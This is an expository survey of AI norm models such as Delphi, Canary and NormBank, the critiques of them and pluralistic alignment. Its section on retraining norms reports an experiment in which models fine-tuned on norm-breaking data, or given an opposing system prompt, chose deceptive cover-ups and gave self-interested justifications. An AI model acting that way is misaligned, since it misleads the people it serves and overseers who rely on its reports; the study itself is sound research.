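Delphi, released in 2021, outputs the verdict that Social Chemistry leaves out. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples from five earlier datasets. People made far fewer judgments than that. About 87 per cent of the examples come from Social Chemistry, which has only 292,000 rules. The researchers produced the extra examples by rewriting each rule as a statement and as a question, with and without its situation. They also used a program to reverse judgments. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is paired with the answer "Yes, it's ok", and a reversed copy, which calls turning down such trips wrong, is paired with "No, it's ok".

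The remaining sources add short moral scenarios, stories in which a character acts well or badly, and offensive social media posts. The posts are meant to teach the model to object to stereotypes, so the choice of data reflects a view about which judgments the model should learn.

The researchers started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that other researchers had already trained further on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. Given an act, Delphi returns one of three labels (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". A user who typed in the punch would get one phrase back, with no sign that any rule supported the opposite judgment.

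### What the 92.8 per cent measures

Delphi's best-known result is a score of 92.8 per cent on unseen examples, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The detailed results show how Delphi's score was calculated. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took 1,000 examples in each of two formats, free answers and yes-or-no answers, and asked three crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's replies was plausible. A majority said yes for 91.2 per cent of the free answers and 94.3 per cent of the yes-or-no answers, and 92.8 is the average of the two. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version of the paper, describes the score as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the annotators' labels, which would be a stricter test.

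GPT-3's 60.2 per cent is the average of two automatic scores for matching the labels, and the model was shown no examples. When the researchers gave it 30 examples and had crowdworkers rate its replies too, it reached 82.8 per cent, which makes the like-for-like gap 10 points rather than 33.

| Test (per cent) | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples | Always giving the commonest label |
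|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers found the reply plausible | 92.8 | 82.8 | – | – |
| Matched the label: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Matched the label, with good and discretionary merged | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Matched the yes-or-no label | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |

On the strictest of these tests, which used three labels, Delphi was right about four times in five. Much of the difficulty was in telling good acts from merely allowed ones. That distinction matters little for some uses, but a system that labels discretionary acts "good" is praising people for choices that its annotators thought were up to the individual.

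These figures don't measure the share of people who agree with Delphi, because a rater can find a reply plausible and still judge the act differently. The test acts also come from the same datasets as the training data, so a model scores higher by learning the habits of the datasets' annotators, who were mostly educated white Americans.

### Details that overturn a norm

Delphi was most impressive on cases where a few added words changed the right answer. It called "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong again. A model that reacted only to "killing" would have misjudged the second case, and one that excused anything done for a child would have misjudged the third. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 cases of this kind, such as mowing the lawn late at night if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi judged 88.7 per cent of them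 correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 at its best.

The ability came more from the variety of the training data than from its quantity. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model only on bare acts, such as "speaking", and it reached 87.1 per cent. A model trained on a mixture that included acts with circumstances attached, such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7 per cent with a seventh as many examples. Delphi still misjudged some unusual combinations. The researchers' examples of its mistakes include "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which few people would find hard to judge.

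*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 155,000 norms based on such details. It is separate from Delphi's Norm Bank. Annotators were given a setting and a behaviour and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected, whereas the usual procedure is to show them a situation and ask for a rule. For instance, a customer in a café is expected to drink coffee, but a barista at work there is not, and neither is a child in a classroom. Annotators built these circumstances from menus of roles, personal attributes, surroundings and other behaviour, a scheme based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of social life as a kind of theatre.

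This kind of reasoning is called non-monotonic. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows, but one more fact can make a norm stop applying. A model also cannot work out the norm for a combination of facts from the norms for each fact alone. Ziems and colleagues point out that a waiter may drink soda, and that people may drink soda while working, but that a waiter may not drink soda while working. So in p(*j* | *s*), *s* has to include every fact that could change the judgment, and no dataset can list all the combinations.

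The best classifier trained on NormBank chose the correct one of the three labels 75.4 per cent of the time for pairs of setting and behaviour it had not seen. People also found the task hard. Outside raters who checked the annotators' work judged only 55 per cent of the situations fully correct. One annotator wrote that people honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another, who apparently did not know the custom, marked this as unexpected.

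Ziems and colleagues chose the words "expected" and "unexpected" to avoid sounding as if they were telling people what to do. But an act counts as expected if duty requires it or if it is very likely, so the label doesn't distinguish what people approve of from what they commonly do.

### Stories, conversations and games

By mid-2022, Delphi's public website had received more than four million queries. Many were in effect requests for advice, and this use drew most of the criticism. Researchers also used norm models to steer other systems, out of public view.

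The simplest way to use a norm model is to have it choose among another model's outputs. Jiang and colleagues had a story-writing model produce several candidates for each next sentence, and Delphi selected the most morally positive one. Raters scored the resulting stories 12 to 30 per cent higher on qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest alternatives, and found the writing no worse. Readers do not always want stories in which everyone behaves well, and the test did not measure that preference.

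Chatbots agreed too readily with their users. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu et al., 2022) gave three leading models of the time the line "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and all three condoned it. The usual remedy was to have the chatbot change the subject, which disrupted conversations and could shut down harmless talk about race or gender. Kim and colleagues wanted chatbots to answer with a reason instead. To avoid paying people to write bad ideas, they had GPT-3 play the speaker who held them. Crowdworkers then wrote tactful replies based on rules of thumb, which produced 58,000 dialogues.

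Kim and colleagues trained Canary on this data. Canary is a norm model that reads a conversation and outputs a safety label and any relevant rules, such as "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." A chatbot receives the rules and uses them in its reply. With Canary's guidance, existing language models gave significantly more socially acceptable answers. Kim and colleagues kept Canary separate from the chatbot so that developers could update the norms without retraining the whole system. The labels also preserve some disagreement among annotators. A remark that only some of them found troubling is labeled "possibly needs caution" or "probably needs caution".

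Games test whether a norm model can guide a whole series of actions. In the text adventure *Zork*, a player can score points by breaking into a house and stealing what is inside. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi to train an agent that would do less of this sort of thing. Consulting an 11-billion-parameter model at every turn would have been too slow, so they passed its judgments on to a model about a hundredth of the size, which learned from records of human and expert play to suggest plausible moves. Each recorded move *a* in context *c* counted in training with a weight proportional to

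1 − p(bad | *c*, *a*),

where the probability comes from Delphi. If Delphi gave a theft a 0.9 probability of being bad, the example had a tenth of its normal weight, and the small model seldom learned to suggest it. The agent then learned to play for points by choosing among the suggestions.

Across 25 games, Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that their agent caused 25 per cent less harm per unit of progress than the least harmful earlier agent (0.33, down from 0.44) and played 4 per cent better than the best-playing one. Total harm fell by 15 per cent, from 1.48 to 1.26. All the agents played badly, and the new one earned less than 4 per cent of the available points, so the experiment covers little beyond the opening scenes. The harm scores are also rough, because crowdworkers who read excerpts agreed with the games' good-or-bad labels only 67 per cent of the time.

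Penalizing an agent for violating norms worked less well than teaching it beforehand which actions not to consider. One variant also subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever a smaller version of Delphi classified a move as wrong, which is essentially the previous section's formula of weighing reward against predicted condemnation. With the penalty added, the agent earned about a third fewer points and did more harm (1.53 compared with 1.26). Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that pursuing two aims at once makes learning noisier, and that ruling out actions beforehand is easier. But this gives up the flexibility that made the formula attractive, because an agent that never considers breaking a vase cannot decide to break one in an emergency.

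### From separate models to general ones

The NormBank results suggested that purpose-built models would lose their lead. Ziems and colleagues asked several models to supply the circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Raters judged 46 per cent of the situations from the best purpose-trained model correct, compared with 61 per cent of those from a version of GPT-3 given only a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 also scored higher than the annotators' own work, but it tended to stick to typical situations, where it is easier to be right.

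The same thing happened on Delphi's own test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, scored 79.4 and 79.5 per cent with no examples in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that models need explicit teaching from a "moral textbook". But Delphi was trained on over a million examples from the sources that supplied the test, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with one group of annotators and their phrasing. Better knowledge of social norms would not close that part.

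A general model learns norms in two stages. It first learns them from large amounts of text in which people describe, break, defend and complain about norms. Post-training then favours some ways of answering over others, for example by having the model criticise its own replies against written principles. Users can get a norm judgment from such a model just by asking, so a separate norm model adds little, and developers now seem to deploy one only rarely.

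A general model has no list of norms to inspect or replace, because its norms are mixed in with grammar and geography. By contrast, a critic of Delphi could open its training data, find the rule about the blender, and see that an annotator had written it. A developer who disliked Canary's rules could replace Canary.

### Retraining a model's norms

The old datasets are still used to train general models. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such material can change a model's conduct, using three models of moderate size (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B). They trained one copy of each model on Social Chemistry rules about fairness and cheating. They trained a second copy on norm-breaking examples, which another language model produced by writing the opposite of each rule and action. The training set had only 2,894 records, and the training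 method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small set of added weights.

On unseen cases, about 92 per cent of the original LLaMA's answers agreed with the norms in the Social Chemistry dataset. Training the model to break those norms lowered agreement to 36 per cent. Training it to follow them also lowered agreement, to 83 per cent, so further training on Social Chemistry did not help a model that had already learned most of the dataset's norms.

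Nguyen and colleagues then gave the models 100 dilemmas and asked them to choose an action and explain it. In some, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In others, a personnel system finds that favouritism got an unqualified person a job. In one favouritism case, the original LLaMA chose to reveal that executives had intervened, citing transparency. The norm-breaking copy chose to state that the investigation had found no problems, and explained that this would "avoid reputational damage".

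Two of the researchers classified a sample of the explanations without knowing which model had written them. The original LLaMA's explanations mostly cited either rules and professional duties or moral principles, in about equal measure. In the norm-breaking copy, 85 per cent of the explanations appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. About 65 per cent of Pixtral's did, though many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen changed less, and about 70 per cent of its explanations remained moral.

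The models taught to break norms largely reproduced the self-interested reasoning in their training examples, which was the main difference between those examples and the norm-following ones. The experiment therefore does not show that a model taught to break norms becomes selfish of its own accord. The percentages for each condition are also based on about 20 explanations. Nor is it always obvious which choice is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues describe keeping a user's secret as the safe option in the first kind of dilemma, but treat concealment as a failing when the reasons given for it are selfish. The experiment is thus better evidence about how models justify their choices than about how often they choose badly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that even the justifications may not reveal what produced a choice.

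A few lines in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation) could undo the norm-breaking training or produce much the same effect without it. When instructed to be honest and fair, the norm-breaking LLaMA appealed to moral principles in all its sampled explanations. With an opposing prompt, 85 per cent of the original model's explanations became self-interested, the same share as after norm-breaking training.

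## The objection that a norm model imposes the majority's view

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website, where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. Within weeks, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argued that a model that outputs moral judgments is prescriptive, however its makers describe it, and that using it turns an average of opinions into a moral standard. The paper added that such a model leaves no room for the dissent through which norms change, and that nobody is accountable for its verdicts.

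Their revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), applies the same arguments to every model of this kind. The first version concluded that moral judgments have no inherent use if no one can hold the judge to account. The revision adds that such judgments are dangerous, and calls the models "unsafe at any accuracy".

### Reporting a norm or laying one down

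Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, but Talat and colleagues argue that a model that outputs moral judgments is unavoidably prescriptive. A user who types in an act gets back "it's bad" rather than "people think it's bad", and calling an act bad means saying that people ought not to do it.

The critics see the same ambiguity in the project's aims. They argue that a tool for describing opinion should be evaluated against the methods social scientists already use, such as surveys and experiments. The Delphi paper instead refers to a "moral textbook" for machines, which a descriptive model does not need. The institute's own newsletter supports the critics' reading, describing Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes" (AI2, 2021).

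Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing their work to the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked thousands of people about their moral views and published the dominant answers for each country or region. The survey's staff do not endorse or enforce those answers by publishing them. Claiming that everyone should abide by the dominant view requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not make.

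The comparison with a survey describes well what a norm model could be, but it does not fit Delphi. A survey result comes with percentages, a named population and a date, so a reader who disagrees with the majority can see how many others do too. In the notation used earlier, a survey reports p(*j* | *s*, *g*) for a stated group *g*. Delphi's website gave a single judgment *j*, without the probability or the group.

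Delphi's answers about abortion show how a norm model can hide disagreement. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that an early version of Delphi answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and that version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll, 59 per cent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent thought it should be illegal. Each of Delphi's answers leaves out one of these groups completely, and no competent survey would have shown such a reversal between software updates.

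Even a proper survey may put some pressure on its readers. Jiang and colleagues say that one can report common moral beliefs without influencing anyone's own. Yet they also cite work by Bicchieri on how people who believe that most others avoid an act become more likely to say that others should avoid it. If so, "most people disapprove" is not a neutral sentence either. Giving percentages and naming the population surveyed weakens the pressure by showing readers that disagreement exists, but doesn't remove it. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model's answers influence people in practice.

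The institute tried to settle the matter with warnings, soon posting a notice on the website that nobody should use Delphi's outputs as advice and later adding terms with three boxes to tick. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, doubted that this was enough. People who set out to mock Delphi found flaws within days, such as its answer that mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children is immoral. But a user with ordinary questions would see mostly sensible answers, and might start to see a machine named after an oracle as a moral authority. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* likewise blamed Delphi's presentation for leading many people to assume that its makers wanted to replace human arbiters of right and wrong. Yejin Choi, who supervised the project, called that "an irrational response".

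### How good a survey Delphi was

If Delphi was a kind of survey, it should have matched the opinions of some population. Two audits bear on whether it did.

Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral views, reworded so that Delphi could answer them. They wrote up to ten prompts for each statement to reduce the effect of any one wording.

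- **Grounds for judgment.** The first questionnaire compares how much weight a person gives to individual autonomy, the community and the divine. Delphi put autonomy first, as younger Americans tend to do.
- **Moral concerns.** The second covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Delphi ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty lowest. American liberals also favour the first two, while conservatives give all five about equal weight.
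- **Utilitarianism.** The third tests two parts of the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Delphi agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harm to some for the greater good.

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's outlook resembled that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the group that probably labelled most of its data. Tests with short stories gave a more mixed result. Delphi accepted harm for the greater good when it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it killed one worker instead of five. It also condemned a family who cooked and ate their dog after a car had killed it, although people who base their ethics on autonomy seldom call this wrong.

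The match with a demographic group is only suggestive, because Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with published findings about people, not with people who had answered the same reworded prompts. Delphi was also sensitive to phrasing. It rejected both the statement that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to tradition and the statement that such an action "may be wrong".

Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, tested the survey comparison more directly. Behind its one phrase, Delphi computes probabilities for yes, no and neutral. If these worked like survey results, they should be close to even where the public is divided. Rystrøm took 21 social issues, from same-sex marriage to the death penalty, from ISideWith, a website that tells Americans which party best matches their views. The measure of public division was

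4*q*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the share who answer yes. It equals 1 when opinion splits evenly and 0.19 when 95 per cent agree. Rystrøm compared it with the entropy of Delphi's probabilities, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and, on the scale used, 1 when the three are equally likely.

The audit found no detectable relation between Delphi's confidence on an issue and how divided the public was about it. Delphi was confident about most issues. With only 21 issues, the audit could have missed a weak relation, but in a real survey the relation would be exact. So the institute could not have turned Delphi into a survey by displaying its probabilities.

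Rystrøm also treated Delphi's probability of "yes" as a prediction of the share of people who would say yes. The prediction was wrong by an average of 39 percentage points for the website's users as a whole. The error was 11 points smaller for Democrats and 14 or 17 points larger for Republicans (the paper gives both figures).

Part of the Democrats' advantage comes from the method. Suppose Delphi gives "yes" a probability of 1, and 90 per cent of a party agree but only 60 per cent of all users do. Delphi's answer will be closer to the party's than to that of all users because the party is more united. But Delphi's answer would be further from that of a party equally united behind "no", so the gap between Democrats and Republicans does show which way Delphi leaned. The exact sizes matter less, since the website's users chose to take part and do not represent Americans as a whole.

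On this evidence, Delphi seems to have presented its annotators' norms as if they were everyone's, so the charge that it imposed the majority's view is slightly inaccurate. This makes the first objection stronger, because a majority view is at least held by most people.

### The weight of an ox

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Researchers who collect labels from crowds rely on the same effect. Talat and colleagues argue that it works only because an ox has a single weight, which anyone can check on a scale. They argue that moral questions have no such answer, and that treating them as if they did is a category error. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe. A model trained on judgments from those places could learn the prejudice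 and output it as a moral verdict.

Jiang and colleagues answer this objection by comparing moral judgments to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. One person's guess may be far off, but the average of many guesses comes closer. If there are objective moral truths, averaging many moral judgments might approach them in the same way. If there are none, the average is a rough first description of the morality that people have constructed. Jiang and colleagues do not choose between these views.

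The marbles example does not justify trusting the average in the Roma case, even if moral truths exist. Each guess combines the true value, the guesser's own error, and any error that all the guessers share. If individual errors are typically about 80 pounds in either direction, averaging 400 guesses reduces them by a factor of √400, or 20, to about 4 pounds. But if a thick coat adds 50 pounds to everyone's guess of the ox's weight, the average will be 50 pounds too high however many people guess. Prejudice is a shared error of this kind, so the ox argument does not need its most disputable premise, that morality has no true answers to find.

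Jiang and colleagues largely accept this objection. They take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for moral principles in the patterns of many people's judgments. Twenty years later he added that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can overrule a widely held belief. Delphi implements the part based on people's judgments but not the part that lets principles overrule them.

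Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asked Delphi about the resulting sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent when the sentence concerned a group defined by wealth or class. Some of these failures may be accurate descriptions, since people in some countries do lack the right in question. When the sentences said "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent, though failures remained for homeless people and people from North Korea.

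Users found other unequal verdicts. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi labelled it okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist, but wrong to tell a Muslim. This might accurately reflect what American annotators think, but their opinions cannot justify treating the two believers differently, however many people share them.

Fraser and colleagues make the same point about any division of opinion, asking what a machine should do if 70 per cent of annotators think an act is right and 30 per cent think it is wrong. In the Moral Machine experiment, a large online study of self-driving cars, most participants preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes. This result describes people's preferences, but Fraser and colleagues reject it as a rule for how a car should behave.

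Jiang and colleagues praised the diversity of their data. Talat and colleagues' second objection to combining judgments is that conflicting judgments are welcome in a description, but a moral standard built from them would contradict itself. This objection has a better reply than the first. Moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so inconsistent inputs need not produce inconsistent results.

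Delphi, however, had no procedure for that work, as Jiang and colleagues partly concede. It labelled practising drums okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. Fraser and colleagues quote a critic of the Moral Machine on why human inconsistency does not excuse this: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy."

### Whether manners are different

The contrast with guessing an ox's weight looks weaker for etiquette. A poll of the neighbours comes close to settling whether running a blender at 5am is rude, so their average answer estimates something real, as the average guess estimated the ox's weight. A majority can hardly be wrong about its own manners, except under pluralistic ignorance, when most people misjudge what the others think.

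In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson similarly distinguishes social norms, which shift and so have to be learned from what other people say, from basic moral norms, which an agent should grasp without such evidence. A system that learns everything from data will be ethical only if its data happens to be good.

This defence works only for a model that can distinguish manners from morals, and Delphi could not. Fraser and colleagues tested it on 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi classified 11 of the 16 as wrong and none as discretionary. Talat and colleagues found that Delphi also failed to separate moral judgments from religious rules and health advice. It output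 the same verdict, "you shouldn't", for drinking coffee "if you're Mormon" and "if you're pregnant".

In their 2025 journal article, Jiang and colleagues defend mixing moral norms with social conventions by citing recent arguments in moral psychology that no coherent distinction exists between the two. But if that is right, they cannot answer the ox argument by saying that they average opinions only on questions where shared opinion determines the right answer.

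Some etiquette is harmful. Suppose that most people in a town dislike the Roma and that by local custom nobody shakes hands with them. A model would correctly predict that a handshake will cause surprise, but an assistant that therefore advised a newcomer not to shake hands with Roma people would help maintain the custom. This rule is as much a matter of manners as the one about the blender, but following it wrongs the Roma. The average is good evidence of what people expect in matters of etiquette, but it does not settle whether to meet those expectations.

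### Norms that change through dissent

Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can look so absurd in the next that people wonder how anyone believed it. Their own examples are the justification of slavery and homophobia. Attitudes to both changed because some people openly disagreed with the accepted view. To disagree, people need to know what the norm is and have some way to challenge it, and Talat and colleagues say a norm model provides neither. They call a standard derived from existing judgments "populism without democracy". It appeals to the majority, but the people it judges have no part in making it and no chance to respond.

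Jiang and colleagues agree that morality changes. They describe Delphi as a snapshot of its training data and say that developers must keep updating such models, with users involved. For their own update, they chose about 78,000 of the questions people had typed into the website, many of them about gender or race, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. The retrained model failed to affirm human rights in 0.7 per cent of cases, down from 1.3 per cent. But the corrections came from paid annotators, so a user who objected to a verdict still had no say in the new one.

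A single verdict also hides change while it is happening. In the experiment on conventions mentioned earlier, a minority won over the whole group once it reached about 25 per cent. A model that always returned the majority's verdict would give the same answer while dissent grew from nothing to 49 per cent. If the model instead reported the share of people holding each view, dissenters could see that their numbers were growing.

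As it stands, though, the argument applies equally to printed etiquette manuals, which are also fixed and cannot respond to objections. Manuals have not stopped manners from changing, because readers can ignore them or write rival ones. The argument therefore works only if people defer to the model more than to a book, or if the model acts on its norms where nobody can see them. The second condition is plausible whenever a norm model works inside another system. When Delphi selected the sentences of a story, for example, readers saw only the story, so they could not dispute Delphi's verdicts.

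### Who answers for a verdict

If an annotator calls an act wrong, someone can in principle ask for her reasons and hold her to them. Delphi reused the words of many annotators to judge acts that none of them had considered, and the annotators neither knew about nor controlled the new verdicts. Talat and colleagues write that the result passes for the voice of the people but is "not a voice of any particular person, organization, or company". They add that European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, which would be hard if the moral judgment were hidden inside a larger system. They would prefer machines that, like seat belts, assist people without making moral judgments.

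Jiang and colleagues reply that humans, not algorithms, should decide whether and how to apply Delphi's output, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. They also say they released the training data without endorsing the judgments in it. This last point tends to support the objection, because the annotators did not give Delphi's verdict and the researchers do not endorse it.

Still, the developers bear some responsibility, because they selected and reworked the training data and revised the system after its racist and sexist answers had spread online. In an article for the Carnegie Council, Allen and Karlan also hold them responsible. They argue that the researchers should have foreseen the abuse because Microsoft had already had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within 24 hours over racist and sexist tweets.

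Allen and Karlan also accuse the Delphi team of dismissing ethical theory as "arbitrary and simplistic" and of using the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" without mentioning the two decades of scholarship they came from, or its arguments that neither approach is enough alone. Allen co-wrote a well-known book in that tradition, so he has a stake in the dispute. But the criticism was fair, and the Delphi paper's July 2022 version cites the book and agrees that machines need both approaches.

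### What the researchers later conceded

The 2025 article concedes several points. It describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of "US participants", and says that most of the data came from educated, white crowdworkers. The article thus names a population, as the comparison with a survey required, but Delphi's answers do not. The article also says that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday ethical decisions, and that theorists and society at large should debate whether a better successor ever could. It calls for systems that respect differences between societies, but maintains that people agree on enough moral matters for machines to learn some universals.

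Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that no longer relies on annotators alone. It breaks a described act into parts and rewordings, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten general rules, such as "do not kill". Where verdicts conflict, a program looks for the judgment that best fits the logical constraints between them. Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid rated it as negative.

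The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on hard cases from the public website, and 2.0 per cent worse on the ordinary test. A critic can also inspect the conflicting verdicts and see which rule decided the case, which partly meets the demand for transparency. But the researchers chose the ten rules, which brings some of their own values into the system. One of their original reasons for learning from examples was to keep those values out as far as possible.

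### From Delphi to chatbots

Several of Delphi's faults were specific to Delphi, since a general chatbot does not have to answer in two words. Asked about abortion, a chatbot can name a country, give the polling figures and explain both positions, which is much closer to what a survey does. The objection about prescription still applies when the chatbot gives a bare verdict, such as telling the woman who laughed at her grandmother's funeral that she was rude. It also applies when the chatbot acts on a norm without giving a verdict, such as by leaving a joke out of a eulogy without saying so.

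The ox argument applies fully here. No amount of additional data will remove a prejudice common to most of the text a model learns from, or to most of the people whose judgments shape its post-training.

Users can argue with a chatbot, which they couldn't do with Delphi, and may get it to back down. But the next user still gets the same default norm, so these arguments are not the public contest over norms that Talat and colleagues had in mind.

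Accountability has improved where a company publishes the principles behind its chatbot, as Anthropic does, because critics can identify who wrote the policy and challenge it. But a chatbot's individual verdicts are harder to trace than Delphi's. A company that sells its chatbot as an adviser also cannot use the simplest defence of Delphi, that it was a research experiment which nobody should consult for advice.

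## The case for representing many groups' norms instead of one

Pluralists agree with the defenders of norm models that an AI system has to know social norms, and with the critics that it should not hold everyone to one group's norms. They think the mistake is modeling only one set, so they propose pluralistic alignment, which means designing a system to serve people with differing values instead of fitting it to a single averaged set.

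Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that post-training usually fits a model to its raters' average preference and so treats their disagreement as noise. As evidence, they compared several language models' answers with survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. Every model's answers were further from the human answers after post-training. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means the two sets of answers are distributed identically. The post-trained models also concentrated their answers on fewer options, which makes them worse at representing a divided public.

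Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people disagree about how to put even broad ideals such as safety and justice into practice, and that developers who stay passive about these disagreements endorse the status quo.

### Three forms of pluralism

Suppose a user asks, "May I call my partner's grandmother by her first name?" Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is inconclusive or if a significant share of people would agree. This question has several reasonable answers but no correct one. They describe three ways a model could take this range of answers into account.

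**Showing the range of reasonable answers.** Sorensen and colleagues call this approach Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. To find the window, a developer could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. Suppose 50 per cent of people would wait for the grandmother to suggest her first name, 30 per cent would call her "Grandma" or use another title, 19 per cent would use her first name at once, and 1 per cent would avoid calling her anything. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a good reply would present the first three options. The reply could still make a rare view look as common as a popular one, so the researchers suggest stating how much support each has.

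**Steering to a named perspective.** If the user adds that the grandmother is Korean and follows Korean manners, a steerable model should answer from that perspective and advise against using her first name. The perspective could also be a religion, a political outlook or a single value, such as informality.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 users asked whether to call the grandmother by her first name, it would tell about 19 of them to do so. This is a strange way to give advice, because the answer each user gets depends on chance. But such a model is useful for other purposes, such as testing a survey before paying people to answer it.

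In the notation used earlier, a distributional model reproduces the full distribution p(*j* | *s*, *g*) for a stated group *g*. Steering lets the user choose *g*, and an Overton-pluralistic reply lists every judgment *j* whose probability is above some threshold.

Each form also needs its own test. For the first, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, recommends measuring both coverage (the share of people's actual views that a reply includes) and validity (the share of the reply's views that people actually hold). A reply that gave the three common answers about the grandmother and made up two more would have 100 per cent coverage but only 60 per cent validity. If only coverage were measured, a model could raise its score by inventing opinions.

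### Choosing a jury

Pluralism is harder when a system has to make a single decision, such as whether to delete a forum comment. Systems usually follow the majority of annotators. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead let the designer choose whose judgments count. They tested the method on detecting toxic comments, where any two annotators disagreed 36 per cent of the time.

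1. Annotators rate comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and state their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each with ratings from five of 17,280 annotators.
2. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It works much like a film recommender, combining the comment's text with the annotator's groups and individual rating habits.
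3. The designer describes who should fill the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men.
4. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result, so that one unusual jury has little effect.

The program can also show a designer the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose the women on a jury of six women and six men would rate a comment 1.4 on average, and the men 0.5. The jury's average is (6 × 1.4 + 6 × 0.5)/12 = 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 for toxicity. Replacing one man with a woman would raise the average to 1.03, and the forum would delete the comment.

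Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the pool of annotators, which was 74 per cent white. Using these juries instead of the standard classifier changed about 14 per cent of decisions, mostly on comments that divided the annotators more than usual. This is a smaller share than the amount of disagreement might suggest.

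Jury learning still produces a single verdict that overrules the minority, but somebody has chosen who makes up the majority and can be asked to defend that choice. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries for this reason. They also warn that an organisation could blame its jury for decisions that are its own responsibility, and that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

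### One model for each community

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that can produce all three forms of pluralism. A large language model works with several smaller ones, each trained further on the writing of one community. In the main experiments there were six of these, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. All six first comment on the user's question, and what happens next depends on the form of pluralism:

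- To show a range of views, the large model summarises the comments in one reply.
- To steer, it picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user named, and bases its reply on that.
- To match a population, it works out the probability of each answer once for each comment. The program then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

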